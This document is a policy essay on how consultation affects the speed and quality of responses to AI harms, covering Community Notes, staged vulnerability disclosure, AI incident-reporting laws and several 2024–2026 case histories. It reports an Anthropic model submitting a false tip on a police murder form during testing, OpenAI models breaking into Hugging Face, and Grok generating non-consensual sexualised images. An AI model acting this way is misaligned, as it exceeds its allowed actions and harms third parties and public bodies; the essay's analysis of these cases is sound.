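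In February 2026 X began a more collaborative procedure for Community Notes, in which an AI model drafts a note, volunteers suggest changes, and the model revises it. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*. Feedback made the notes more helpful, but only 1.8% reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone. The collaborative notes that received a verdict also took longer to receive it.

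Each revision needs new ratings, which means more work for volunteers, but only 41% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second. The median collaborative note attracted five raters, about half the number a note needs. Comparing these notes with other kinds may be unfair, because 76.5% of the posts had no other kind of note and may have been harder to correct.

### Reporting and agreeing

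X also collects reports, which allows a comparison of the two kinds of participation in one system. Users can request a note on a post or ask X's chatbot whether the post is true. Miller and colleagues describe four lists of posts that AI writers can work from. The largest list includes a post after a single signal, such as a question to the chatbot, while the smallest requires several explicit requests.

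| | Largest list | Smallest list |
|---|---|---|
| Posts a day | 24,389 | 428 |
| Median age of a post on the list | 3.1 hours | 10.1 hours |
| Share of posts with helpful human notes that the list included | 73.4% | 24.3% |

Acting on a single report lets writers start about seven hours earlier and catch three times as many of the posts that people later corrected. It also makes the list 57 times as long, and most of the posts on it need no correction. Software can do much of the sorting. X's program discards about 83% of the largest list before it tries to write anything.

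Agreement is harder to speed up with software, because the rule is meant to find out what people with different views accept. But more raters should still shorten the wait, since a note needs about ten ratings however many people take part. If twice as many volunteers rated each note, it would collect ten ratings in about half the time, whereas a committee that needs every member's consent would tend to slow down as it grew. The new raters would need varied views, though, because ten people who always agree with one another would not meet the algorithm's requirement.

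In an AI incident, a company could investigate after one credible report and pause the system on the judgment of a few staff, then seek wider agreement on a public explanation. If it waited to pause the system until people who usually disagree all accepted the evidence, most of the damage would often already be done.

Reusing corrections that people have already agreed on can also save time. Arora and colleagues looked for Bluesky posts that repeated claims corrected by notes on X. Of 340 claims, 140 recurred on Bluesky, in 916 posts. For 48% of these posts, the note already existed when the post appeared, so a warning could have gone up immediately. For the others, the median wait for a note was about half a day.

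In a test on new Bluesky posts, 72.6% of the software's matches between notes and posts were correct, so more than a quarter of the warnings would have been misplaced. A person could check each match before the warning appeared, which should take much less time than finding ten raters for a new note.

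## Case histories of emergency responses

Incident databases rarely record when each party joined a response. For five well-known cases from 2024 to 2026, though, news reports and official notices give enough dates to work out who acted first and who found out late. Computer security has the longest experience with the choices these cases involve, because anyone who finds a flaw in popular software has to decide whom to tell before a fix exists.

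### Staged disclosure

Security researchers usually reveal a flaw in stages, starting with the people who can fix it:

1. The finder privately tells the company or volunteers who maintain the software.
2. The maintainers tell others who need their own fix, such as firms that build the same code into their products.
3. The maintainers publish the fix and a warning.
4. The finder publishes the technical details once users have had time to install the fix.

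Each additional organisation told about a flaw may help fix it, but may also leak it to attackers. If each has a 1% chance of leaking it in any month, ten organisations have a 55% chance of keeping it secret for six months, and fifty have a 5% chance. Telling many organisations is therefore much riskier when the fix takes half a year than when it takes a few days.

People who find software flaws also set deadlines, so that a slow company can't leave its users uninformed indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in many firms' software, normally gives a firm 90 days to fix one. If the firm meets the deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing details. If attackers are already using the flaw, it allows only seven days, because secrecy then does little to protect users.

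Poor choices about whom to tell first can delay a response. In June 2017 Google researchers told chip makers about Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in processors that let one program read another's data. The companies kept the flaws secret for seven months while they prepared fixes. Intel did not tell the US government's computer emergency team, which learned of the flaws when the news leaked in January 2018. Smaller cloud providers found out at the same time as potential attackers and had to start work that their larger rivals had begun months before. Telling every cloud provider would have made an earlier leak more likely, but it is hard to see why Intel left out a government team whose job was to warn others.

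A flaw that threatens nobody yet doesn't need to be kept private. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a simplified version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing at once let other cryptographers study the work without putting anyone at risk.

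### Reporting deadlines for AI incidents

Staged disclosure is mostly voluntary, but several new laws require AI companies to report serious incidents to the authorities. In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act sets the rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission published draft guidance on them in September 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance for Serious AI Incidents*. AI CERTs, a training company, gives the deadlines in its summary of the draft.

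The two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, apply to developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models. CounselStack reproduces SB 53's reporting section, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives the RAISE Act's deadlines.

| Law | Who receives the report | Ordinary deadline | Shorter deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | 15 days | 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or damage to critical infrastructure |
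| California, SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent, to a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | The same 24-hour rule as California |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, calls the RAISE Act's 72-hour deadline a marked departure from California's law. New York's office has begun registering large developers, and the state's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies Illinois as another state with incident reporting.

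Under all three laws, the reporting period begins when the company becomes aware of the incident, so the deadlines do not shorten the time before anyone notices. In New York, the period can begin slightly before a formal finding, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

The state reporting sections also don't require a company to tell the people or organisations it has harmed. Both states will accept reports from the public, but their offices are required to review only those from developers, even though journalists, users and other outsiders discover many incidents first. Both states keep the reports confidential. California will publish anonymised totals once a year, with the first due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

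Narrow definitions exclude some incidents. California counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was physically hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply and that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote it, thought the narrower law was a mistake. A broader definition would produce more false alarms, but reviewing a report is much less disruptive than pausing a system.

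Several authorities may also receive reports about the same incident, or one may have a report that the others need. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states share confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. The EU has reduced the number of authorities overseeing some systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office now supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines.

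Under the draft EU guidance, an authority has seven days to react once it receives a report. With the 15-day reporting limit, official action could come up to 22 days after the company discovers the incident. These laws are therefore better suited to investigating an incident or preventing the next one than to stopping harm that spreads in hours.

### Weaknesses in cryptography, 2026

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI used staged disclosure for weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had separately found these weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The joint statement by Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI describes these events, and The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) adds details about the official notices.

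| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| "Recent months" before December | The companies find the weaknesses and report them to the US government |
| 2 December | The National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies announce that American companies have disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use |
| 5 December | The companies confirm that the discoveries are theirs, without naming an algorithm |
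| First half of 2027 | Both companies aim to finish moving their own systems to newer cryptography |

The companies also consulted the government about what to disclose and when. Officials briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency before the announcement, according to The Record (December 2026). Banks, hospitals and most of the world's cryptographers had to wait for the announcement, and they still don't know which algorithms have the weaknesses.

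Secrecy was easier to justify here than for an ordinary software flaw. Nobody can patch a mathematical weakness quickly, and naming the algorithm would show attackers where to look. Operators also don't need the details to know the remedy, because everyone is advised to move to the post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics and can resist quantum computers. The details would still help a hospital decide which systems to move first.

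A long, open process made that simple advice possible. NIST, the US standards agency, invited proposals for post-quantum cryptography in December 2016. Teams around the world submitted designs and spent years trying to break one another's. In 2022 two researchers broke a promising candidate called SIKE on an ordinary computer in about an hour. NIST published the first standards in August 2024, and they were ready when the government needed something to recommend in December 2026.

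The early secrecy caused confusion. On 2 December a federal statement said there was no immediate and widespread threat, while an NSA notice called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information. Reuters could not reconcile the two at the time, and outsiders had no technical details to check. The descriptions may be compatible, since a threat can be serious without being immediate.

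Government influence over the timing is also a concern, because the NSA breaks codes to gather intelligence and might benefit from a delay. There is no evidence that it sought one. However, the companies are withholding the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the public waited. The companies could give those dates to an independent reviewer without revealing how the attacks work.

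The two companies found the weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that other laboratories may find them too. That limits how long secrecy can be useful. The companies' statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

### A false tip to Philadelphia police, 2026

In Philadelphia the company and the affected public body learned of the problem at different times. WADK's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, an ABC report, gives the main dates:

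- **18 July, 11:27 p.m.** Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submits a form on a police website about unsolved murders. It says that it may have information and recalls seeing someone who matched a description.
- **28 September.** Anthropic discovers what the model did.
- **7 October.** Anthropic tells the police.
- **9 October.** Anthropic publishes a report on this and similar incidents.

The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts and entering personal data, but did not cover submitting forms. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police later found the message in their records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to an investigator.

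The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to notice the incident and nine more to notify the police, so about 89% of the delay came before the company knew. A rule requiring it to consult the police sooner could have shortened only the last nine days. New York's 72-hour deadline would have cut six of those days, if it had applied to this kind of incident and the state office had passed the report on immediately. California's 15-day deadline would not have shortened the delay.

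Involving the police earlier could have helped with detection, but only if they could have recognised that an AI system wrote the message. If the model had identified itself and given a contact address, a police employee could have written to Anthropic in July. This would have taken very little effort and required no prior agreement.

The delay seems to have done little damage because the police already had safeguards. Staff check every tip before an investigator follows it up, and a tip is only a lead until someone finds supporting evidence. Officials didn't explain why the message went to spam, so luck may have played some part. A website that acted on forms automatically, such as one for cancelling a benefit payment, could have harmed someone during those 81 days.

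Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) notes that the company briefed the White House and notified each affected agency. The company left most organisations unnamed, both at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This was a form of staged disclosure, but it began late. The company says it has ended the testing process involved and improved its monitoring, which addresses most of the delay.

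### Sexualised images from Grok, 2026

Users of Elon Musk's social network X can ask Grok, a chatbot made by his company xAI, to edit pictures. In late December 2025, many began asking it to undress women in photographs or put them in revealing clothes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, some of which appeared to show children. Regulators knew of the problem by the start of January, but they responded in different ways.

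| Date in 2026 | Action |
|---|---|
| 2 January | India's technology ministry gives X 72 hours to report on its response; French ministers refer the images to prosecutors |
| 5 January | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, says that it has urgently contacted X |
| 8 January | The European Commission orders X to keep its internal documents about Grok |
| 9 January | X limits some image requests to paying subscribers |
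| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | X says that Grok will stop editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing |
| 26 January | The Commission opens a formal investigation |
| 2 December | An EU ban on such systems takes effect |

Authorities moved at different speeds largely because they chose different kinds of action. A ministry that can block a website needs only one order, while an investigator has to collect evidence and hear the company's answer. Blocking stopped many users in Indonesia and Malaysia from making more images, but it also cut off harmless uses. Both countries restored access within about three weeks, after X promised safeguards, so the blocks worked as provisional measures. The EU's Digital Services Act also allows interim orders in urgent cases, but the Commission did not issue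 one in January.

X had the quickest means of stopping the harm but took 12 days after India's demand to announce a general restriction. We can't tell which government's pressure mattered most, because several acted in the same week. Reporters could still obtain some sexualised images weeks after the restriction.

In June 2025, Britain's Parliament passed a law making it a crime to create intimate images of adults without their consent, but ministers did not bring the offence into force that year. On 12 January they promised to do so, and it took effect in February. Passing a new law would have taken much longer, but if ministers had brought the offence into force in 2025, it would have been available when the images first appeared.

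EU legislators also used a law that was already in progress, adding the ban to the simplification package the Commission had proposed in November 2025. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, explains that the ban covers AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect 11 months after India's demand, which is quick for EU legislation but was far too slow to contain the original harm.

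The people in the pictures had the least influence over what happened. They could complain after an image appeared, and some did publicly, but others may never have learned that one existed. The new EU rule gives adults something like a veto over intimate images of themselves. Under that veto, the default is that no image exists, so waiting for consent does no harm.

### AI-voiced robocalls in New Hampshire, 2024

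The American response to robocalls, automated phone calls that play a recorded or artificial voice, is a clear case of a regulator consulting the public before an emergency. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a robocall in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's presidential primary.

| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) opens a public inquiry into AI and unwanted calls |
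| 16 January 2024 | The comment period ends; 26 state attorneys general have urged the FCC to treat AI voices as artificial voices |
| 21 January | Voters receive the calls |
| 22 January | New Hampshire's attorney general announces an investigation and tells voters to disregard the message |
| 23 January | The primary takes place |
| 6 February | The attorney general names a Texas company as the source, and the FCC orders a telephone company to stop carrying illegal traffic |
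| 8 February | The FCC rules that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under existing law |

The ruling came 18 days after the calls and took effect immediately. It confirmed that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991's restrictions on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" covered voices made with AI. Callers therefore generally need the recipient's consent before using an AI voice.

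The inquiry had allowed 62 days for comments and replies, and the FCC ruled 23 days after that period ended. If it had started the same process on the day of the calls, it would have ruled on 15 April, after many other states had held their primaries. Consulting in advance therefore appears to have saved about two months.

But that comparison may overstate the benefit, because the FCC was interpreting an existing law rather than writing a new rule and might have done so without an inquiry. In that case the inquiry saved no time, although it probably made the ruling easier to defend. The commissioners could point to state officials from both parties who had supported the same reading before anyone knew about the New Hampshire calls. For new duties, such as requiring callers to disclose that they are using AI, the FCC followed its usual process, proposing rules in August 2024 and asking for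 public comment.

The ruling also didn't limit the original harm, because the calls had already ended. The attorney general's warning, issued the day after the calls, was more useful for that and needed no consultation. The source was easier to find because telephone companies already had a group that traces illegal calls from one network to the next. The FCC's later $6 million fine against the political consultant behind the calls relied on a different rule, which bans falsifying caller ID to cause harm. So the quick ruling mainly helped with later calls, because it gave officials a firmer basis to act against anyone who used an AI voice without consent.

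### AI-found software flaws, 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source organisations early access to a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws. This applied staged disclosure to a whole AI model and let organisations that defend important software look for flaws before similar tools became widely available.

In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported that maintainers were now learning of flaws found with AI faster than they were fixing them.

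Open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, often depends on a few volunteers. They have to check that each reported security flaw is real, fix it and make sure the fix doesn't break something else. In January 2026, the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program used on a huge number of devices, stopped paying for reports after many worthless AI-written ones had used up their time.

Genuine reports can also cause trouble when they arrive faster than a project can handle them. Suppose a project receives ten a week, fixes four, and deals with them in order of arrival. A report that arrives after about the ninth week will still be waiting when a 90-day disclosure deadline passes, so the finder must either publish an unfixed flaw or abandon the deadline. If finders sent a tested repair with each report and the project could fix eight a week, reports would not start missing the deadline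 for about a year.

Staged disclosure includes maintainers by telling them about flaws early. But they have little say over how many reports arrive or when the disclosure deadline starts running, and they can't make others share the work. Finders could agree on a weekly limit with each project, send the most dangerous flaws first, and offer money or staff for repairs. This would delay some reports, but a report can't protect anyone until somebody has time to act on it. The limit should not apply to flaws that attackers are already using.

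Many software maintainers agree that a flaw needs repair but lack the time to fix it, so adding capable people would speed up the response. The volunteers who fought the Conficker worm in 2009 had a similar shortage. In the committee problem, by contrast, more participants make agreement harder.

### Preparation and exclusion

The five cases suggest that consultation helps speed most when it produces something that officials or companies can use immediately.

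| Case | Available beforehand | Main source of delay | Who had too little information or influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | Post-quantum standards from an open competition | Replacing old systems | Operators and outside researchers |
| Philadelphia | Staff checks on every tip | Anthropic's late detection | The police |
| Grok | Powers to block sites; a UK offence not yet in force | X's slow restriction and the limited use of emergency powers | People in the images |
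| Robocalls | A 1991 law and a public inquiry | Tracing the source | The targeted voters, though this caused no clear delay |
| Software flaws | Disclosure deadlines and early access for defenders | Too few people to make repairs | Volunteer maintainers |

The cryptography case provides the strongest evidence that prior participation made quick action possible. Officials needed a replacement that outsiders had tried hard to break, and they could not have produced one in a few weeks. The FCC's inquiry probably helped too, but the ruling also depended on a 1991 law. In the earlier break-even calculation, consultation that ends before an emergency adds no delay while harm accumulates.

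Prior consultation does not guarantee that anyone will use the result. Britain had an offence ready but not in force, and the EU had interim powers that it did not use against Grok in January. Preparation also takes effort that may be wasted if the expected emergency never comes, and case histories of emergencies can't show how often that happens. These five cases are well documented partly because they attracted a lot of attention, so they may not be typical.

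The link between excluding stakeholders and delay is clearest for software flaws. Maintainers need time and money more than a say in decisions, and the backlog of unfixed flaws grows if the people who find them don't consider maintainers' capacity. Leaving out the police in Philadelphia added nine days but could not have caused the 72 days before Anthropic noticed. Secrecy in the cryptography case may have delayed some operators, but we can't tell by how much without the discovery dates.

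The people in the Grok images could have helped detect the problem and decide what the restriction should cover. They did not need to approve it, and asking each of them first would have prolonged the harm. A standing contact for complaints, with staff who could switch off the feature, would have given them influence when it could save time. Similarly, a website owner could alert an AI company to a misbehaving model much sooner if the model gave a contact address that somebody monitored.

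## Studies of decision quality and public acceptance

The emergency cases show who acted and when, but not whether a slower decision with more people involved would have been better. To test that, researchers need many similar decisions, some with wide participation and some with little. The largest collection is in environmental policy, where agencies have consulted the public about rivers, forests and waste sites for decades and researchers have published thousands of case studies. On public acceptance, the best evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers describe the same decision to different groups and change only who took part in making it.

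### How case studies become data

Researchers combine these cases using a method called a case survey. Trained readers answer the same questions about each published case, mostly with scores, so that accounts by different authors can be compared.

*Democracy in Practice* (Beierle and Cayford, 2002) uses 239 cases from 30 years of public involvement in environmental decisions. In related work, Beierle and Cayford list five goals for participation: bringing public values into decisions, improving decision quality, resolving conflict, building trust and informing the public. They concluded that participation had improved environmental policy and educated people.

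*Learning in participatory environmental governance* (Newig, Jager and colleagues, 2019) describes a larger database that a German-led group built later. The group searched in four languages and found more than 2,000 cases from Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. Only 639 had enough detail to score, and the group chose 307 of those at random.

Three people read each case separately and scored it using the rules in *Comparative analysis of public environmental decision-making processes* (Newig, Adzersen and colleagues, 2013). They were to rely first on evidence in the text, then on the case author's well-argued judgments, and only then on informed guesses. They discussed mistakes but did not have to agree, and the group averaged their scores, giving more weight to confident ones. Agreement between readers was 0.73, where 1 would be perfect.

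The most important score measures the environmental standard of the final decision on a scale from −4 to 4. A plan that would not change a polluted river's current trend scores 0. A plan that would achieve everything possible with current knowledge scores 4, and one that approaches the worst case scores −4.

### Power, trust and stronger decisions

Newig and colleagues then estimated how strongly each feature of a process predicted its result, holding the other features constant. The table gives standardised effects, so they can be compared. An effect of 0.21 means that a rise of one standard deviation in the feature went with a rise of 0.21 standard deviations in the result. Effects in brackets are not statistically significant.

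| Feature of the process | Local knowledge and new ideas in the decision | Environmental standard of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Power given to participants | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Trust among participants and towards government | (0.14) | 0.20 |
| Willingness to cooperate | (0.12) | 0.19 |
| Structured methods and skilled facilitation | 0.46 | (0.10) |
| Amount of communication | −0.16 | (0.07) |
| Representation of people outside government | (0.06) | (−0.10) |
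| Length of the process | (0.01) | (0.05) |

These effects are modest. If two processes differed only in how much power participants had, by two standard deviations, we would expect their decisions to rank at about the 42nd and 58th percentiles. The full model explained 34% of the variation in environmental standards.

Depth of participation predicted stronger decisions, but width did not. Including more interests or more sectors of society also made no significant difference. Facilitators and structured ways of collecting information helped local knowledge reach the decision, but more communication without those methods seemed to get in the way. Newig, Kochskämper and colleagues (2017) reported similar results in *Can participation improve environmental governance?*, a smaller comparison of three water-planning processes. The best plans came from a well-facilitated, two-way discussion that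 led stakeholders to volunteer commitments.

An agency that is keen to protect a river may also be more willing to share power with local conservation groups, in which case its plan would be strong whoever took part. In an early analysis of 307 cases, most of the correlations between participation and environmental standards disappeared once researchers adjusted for the agency's own goals. In the 2023 meta-analysis of 305 cases, they remained after the same kind of adjustment. Power given to participants was again the most stable predictor, but this time representation and the participants' own views on the environment also mattered. Intense communication went with stronger conservation measures but not with stronger protection of human health.

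The contradictory results on representation and on agency goals suggest that these findings depend on how researchers set up the analysis. The effect of sharing power holds up best.

### Time, deadlock and published cases

Longer processes did not lead to stronger decisions or bring more local knowledge into them. Participants did learn more in longer processes (an effect of 0.18), which might help the next time their community faces a problem. These results give groups that consult little reason to prolong the process. They don't show that a consultation lasting hours would work as well, since most of the cases were planning decisions and the scoring rules count participation in months.

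The 2019 study used the length of a process only to explain results, and did not estimate whether wider or deeper participation made a process longer. The database has most of the data needed to test this. Readers recorded when events first pointed towards a decision, when the process began and ended, and how many hours each participant spent. They also recorded the decision rule, from one person deciding alone to unanimity. Researchers could use these data to compare the speed and quality of decisions made with vetoes and with majority votes.

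A bigger gap is that the estimates of decision quality leave out deadlocks, because a process that ended without a decision had nothing to score. The main estimate uses 276 of the 307 cases, and some of the missing ones may be deadlocks. In this evidence, then, sharing power is associated with stronger decisions when the parties reach one. The estimates don't include the consequences of never reaching one, which are a large part of the case against vetoes.

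Seeking agreement may also lower decision quality. Beierle reports a suggestion from 2000 that stakeholder processes should put less emphasis on consensus and more on competent problem-solving, even if not everyone accepts the result.

The cases are probably not typical either. Newig and colleagues point out that scholars have never written about most environmental decisions. Researchers are more likely to write up a process that was unusual, or one they helped to run. Readers noted whether an author had organised or joined the process, but the 2019 estimates don't include this as a factor. Random selection from the 639 usable cases doesn't remove the bias, because it arises when researchers choose which processes to write about.

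People who enjoyed a friendly process may describe its outcome too favorably, which would exaggerate the effects of trust and cooperation. Newig and colleagues think this distortion is small because most case authors assessed the text of the agreement themselves.

### From rivers and waste sites to AI

The environmental score measures how far a decision favours nature, not whether the decision was correct or its benefits outweighed its harms. A ban that did enormous economic damage to save a small pond could score well. The closest equivalent for AI would be how strictly a rule limits a system. Participation might make AI rules stricter, but the break-even calculation requires an estimate of how much consultation reduces the chance of a bad measure, which the environmental studies can't provide.

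The people involved are also different. People who live near a river can meet in a hall, and they know where it floods. The people harmed by an AI system may live in many countries and not know about one another, and the developer holds much of the technical evidence. Still, those harmed often have the kind of first-hand knowledge that structured methods brought into environmental decisions. The environmental findings are most relevant to rule-making and emergency preparation, when there is time for a facilitator and several meetings, and have very little bearing on the first six hours of an incident.

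For *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) had lay people read short stories about harms from AI in the media, such as political manipulation, suggest remedies, and rate how much they agreed with each remedy and how urgent it was. The researchers estimated the costs themselves. A language model then rewrote each story as if a set of remedies were in force, and a model that imitated lay people's ratings estimated how much milder the harm had become. Software searched for the sets with the best combination of harm reduction, low cost and public support.

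The answer depended on how the researchers weighted those three things. With equal weights, the software chose only a few cheap and popular measures. When harm reduction counted most, it chose many more. Public ratings can therefore be combined with expert ones, but somebody still has to decide how much they count. Public and expert views can also conflict. Lay people rated legal action against news organisations that spread fake news about 14 out of 21, while at least one of the experts considered it infeasible.

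This work measures how much harm people think a policy would prevent, and nobody has checked the choices against real results. It may do more to speed up decisions than to make them more accurate. If officials already had public ratings of possible remedies, a small team could consult the ratings within an hour without gathering anyone.

### Accepting the process and accepting the decision

Participation may make people more willing to accept a decision even if it doesn't make the decision better. Bernauer and Gampfer ran an experiment on international climate policy with American and Indian citizens, and a similar experiment later surveyed Chinese citizens. According to a review by Beyers and Arras (2020), *Stakeholder consultations and the legitimacy of regulatory decision‐making*, both found that people thought better of a procedure that consulted business and civil society groups. The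 Chinese participants thought worse of one that consulted only business. But neither experiment measured whether people accepted the decision itself, or whether they would accept one that cost them money.

Beyers and Arras sent 2,138 Belgian citizens and 228 leaders of food, packaging and hospitality companies a newspaper article about an invented rule that would require organic packaging for all food. Each person read one of five versions, which differed only in whom the agency had consulted, and then judged both the procedure and the rule. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1.

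| Whom the agency consulted | Citizens' rating of the procedure | Company leaders' rating of the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| A committee of business groups | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| A committee of consumer groups | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| A committee of both | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Anyone, in an open online consultation | 0.44 | 0.39 |

Citizens rated a business-only committee no higher than no consultation at all. Citizens and company leaders both rated the mixed committee highest, although among company leaders the difference between it and the open consultation was too small to be reliable.

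No kind of consultation made the rule itself more acceptable. Citizens rated it 0.71 when the agency had consulted nobody, and their ratings did not differ significantly in any other version. Company leaders rated it about 0.60 in every version. People seem to have judged the rule by what it did and the procedure by who took part in it.

Beyers and Arras still argue that a fair procedure helps with people hostile to regulation. Among right-wing citizens, those who thought well of the procedure were much more likely to accept the rule. In their model, raising a very right-wing citizen's opinion of the procedure from 0.35 to 0.51, the gap between no consultation and a mixed committee, would raise that person's acceptance of the rule from 0.56 to 0.67. For a very left-wing citizen, acceptance would rise from 0.80 to 0.85.

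If a better opinion of the procedure caused greater acceptance, the mixed committee should have raised citizens' average acceptance of the rule by about 0.08. An experiment of this size would have detected that, but the average did not change. More likely, much of the influence runs the other way, and people who like a rule judge the agency's procedure more generously.

Other studies also cast doubt on whether consultation changes people's minds. Dellmuth and Tallberg used surveys from 26 countries and found that public confidence in the United Nations depended largely on its results and not on whom it consulted. In an experiment on openness, Beyers and Arras report that publishing how officials reached a decision had little effect and sometimes made people more critical. Explaining the reasons for a policy worked better, and regulators can do that even when they must act quickly.

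The experiment is limited by its samples, since only 4.4% of the invited company leaders took part and the citizens came from an opt-in panel. The "nobody" version also stated that the agency had involved neither business nor consumer groups, because readers of an earlier draft had complained that they couldn't judge a procedure they knew nothing about. Real announcements seldom mention who wasn't involved, so the experiment may exaggerate how much consultation improves a procedure's image.

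### Fairness when waiting does harm

This evidence does not show whether people would value a fair process if they knew it delayed their protection. Beyers and Arras varied who took part but not how long the process took. The packaging rule they studied was also not urgent, so their participants had nothing to lose by preferring more consultation.

An experiment in *The public's preferred level of involvement in local policy-making* asked 270 people to rate a local decision in which citizens held 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the say and the government held the rest. Differences between the five versions accounted for about 40% of the variation in ratings. An equal split scored highest, although 75% for citizens was not reliably worse. The overall rating averaged efficiency with fairness, legitimacy and five other qualities, so it can't show whether people would give up some fairness for speed.

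A direct test would be fairly cheap. Participants could read one of three versions of a story about a chatbot that is leaking medical records. In the first, a regulator pauses the chatbot within six hours without consulting anyone. In the second, the regulator spends two days consulting patients and hospitals before acting, while more records leak. In the third, it pauses the chatbot at once and consults before making the pause permanent. With about 430 people per version, as in the Belgian experiment, researchers could detect differences of roughly 0.04 on the 0–1 scale. If the third version scored as high on legitimacy as the second, regulators would have good reason to think that provisional measures do little harm to their legitimacy.

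I suspect most people would forgive the lack of consultation if the harm were obvious, but would be less forgiving if they doubted the harm was real or if the pause cut off something they needed.

### Whom AI developers consult

Most AI companies that involve stakeholders do so to sell a better product. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, whose review of official guidance came up earlier, also surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. The 29 organisations that issued the guidance expect participation to improve decisions in ways relevant to fast-moving harms. Of these, 22 said it would help anticipate risks, and 15 said it would let outsiders monitor systems, including after release.

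In the survey, the most common reasons for involving stakeholders were to understand their needs (58%) and their concerns (52%). Only 14% wanted to increase public trust, and 11% wanted to give people affected by the system some say in it. Legal requirements motivated 28%, but those who chose this reason ranked it second in importance.

Companies also mostly spoke to the people who would use their product. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* reports that 58% had involved typical users. While 32% said that their system affected people who didn't use it, only 11% had involved any of them. For the general public, 28% said that their system affected them, but only 4% had involved them. Developers were no more likely to involve a group they expected to affect than one they didn't.

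Most contact with stakeholders came late, when people tested a prototype or the finished interface. None of the ten interviewees had decided a system's purpose with the people it would affect, and most said that management had set it. Eight saw possible conflicts between stakeholders' input and their company's commercial interests. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that managers cared only about bad press.

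The sample is small and mostly British, and 99 of the 130 participants came from a website that pays people to answer surveys. The researchers think their participants were probably more interested in stakeholder involvement than most, so ordinary practice may be worse than the study found.

The survey didn't cover incidents, but it helps explain why outsiders so often find problems before the company does. A developer that has spoken only to its customers has no contacts among the other people its system affects, so when something goes wrong, neither side knows whom to contact. The companies in the survey had little commercial reason to find those people in advance, so the researchers suggest making it a legal duty.

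### When organised interests take the seats

Critics argue that wider participation mostly gives more influence to groups that already have it, because lobbyists and professional campaigners take part and the public rarely does. The process of setting Europe's AI standards, in which companies may have held a majority of seats, gives this objection some support.

The studies of quality and acceptance suggest that who attends matters a great deal. In the 2023 meta-analysis, participants' environmental views were among the strongest predictors of the result, so a group made up only of developers would probably write a weaker rule than a mixed group. The Belgian citizens were not persuaded by a committee of business groups.

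Opening a consultation to everyone doesn't solve the problem, because organised groups are the first to take part. The citizens in that experiment preferred a closed committee with both sides on it to an open consultation. This suits urgent decisions, because a regulator can appoint a balanced panel of ten people before anything goes wrong and call them within an hour, which it can't do with the general public. But somebody has to choose the ten, and the choice would need to be public and open to challenge.

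Balance among organised groups still leaves out people who belong to none of them. Beierle and Cayford found in *Evaluating Dispute Resolution as an Approach to Public Participation* that negotiations to settle environmental disputes did far worse than other kinds of participation at spreading benefits to the wider public. Many made little effort to inform or consult people outside the negotiations, and any trust that developed was often limited to the few negotiators. Leaving the public out could then make the agreement harder for officials to carry out.

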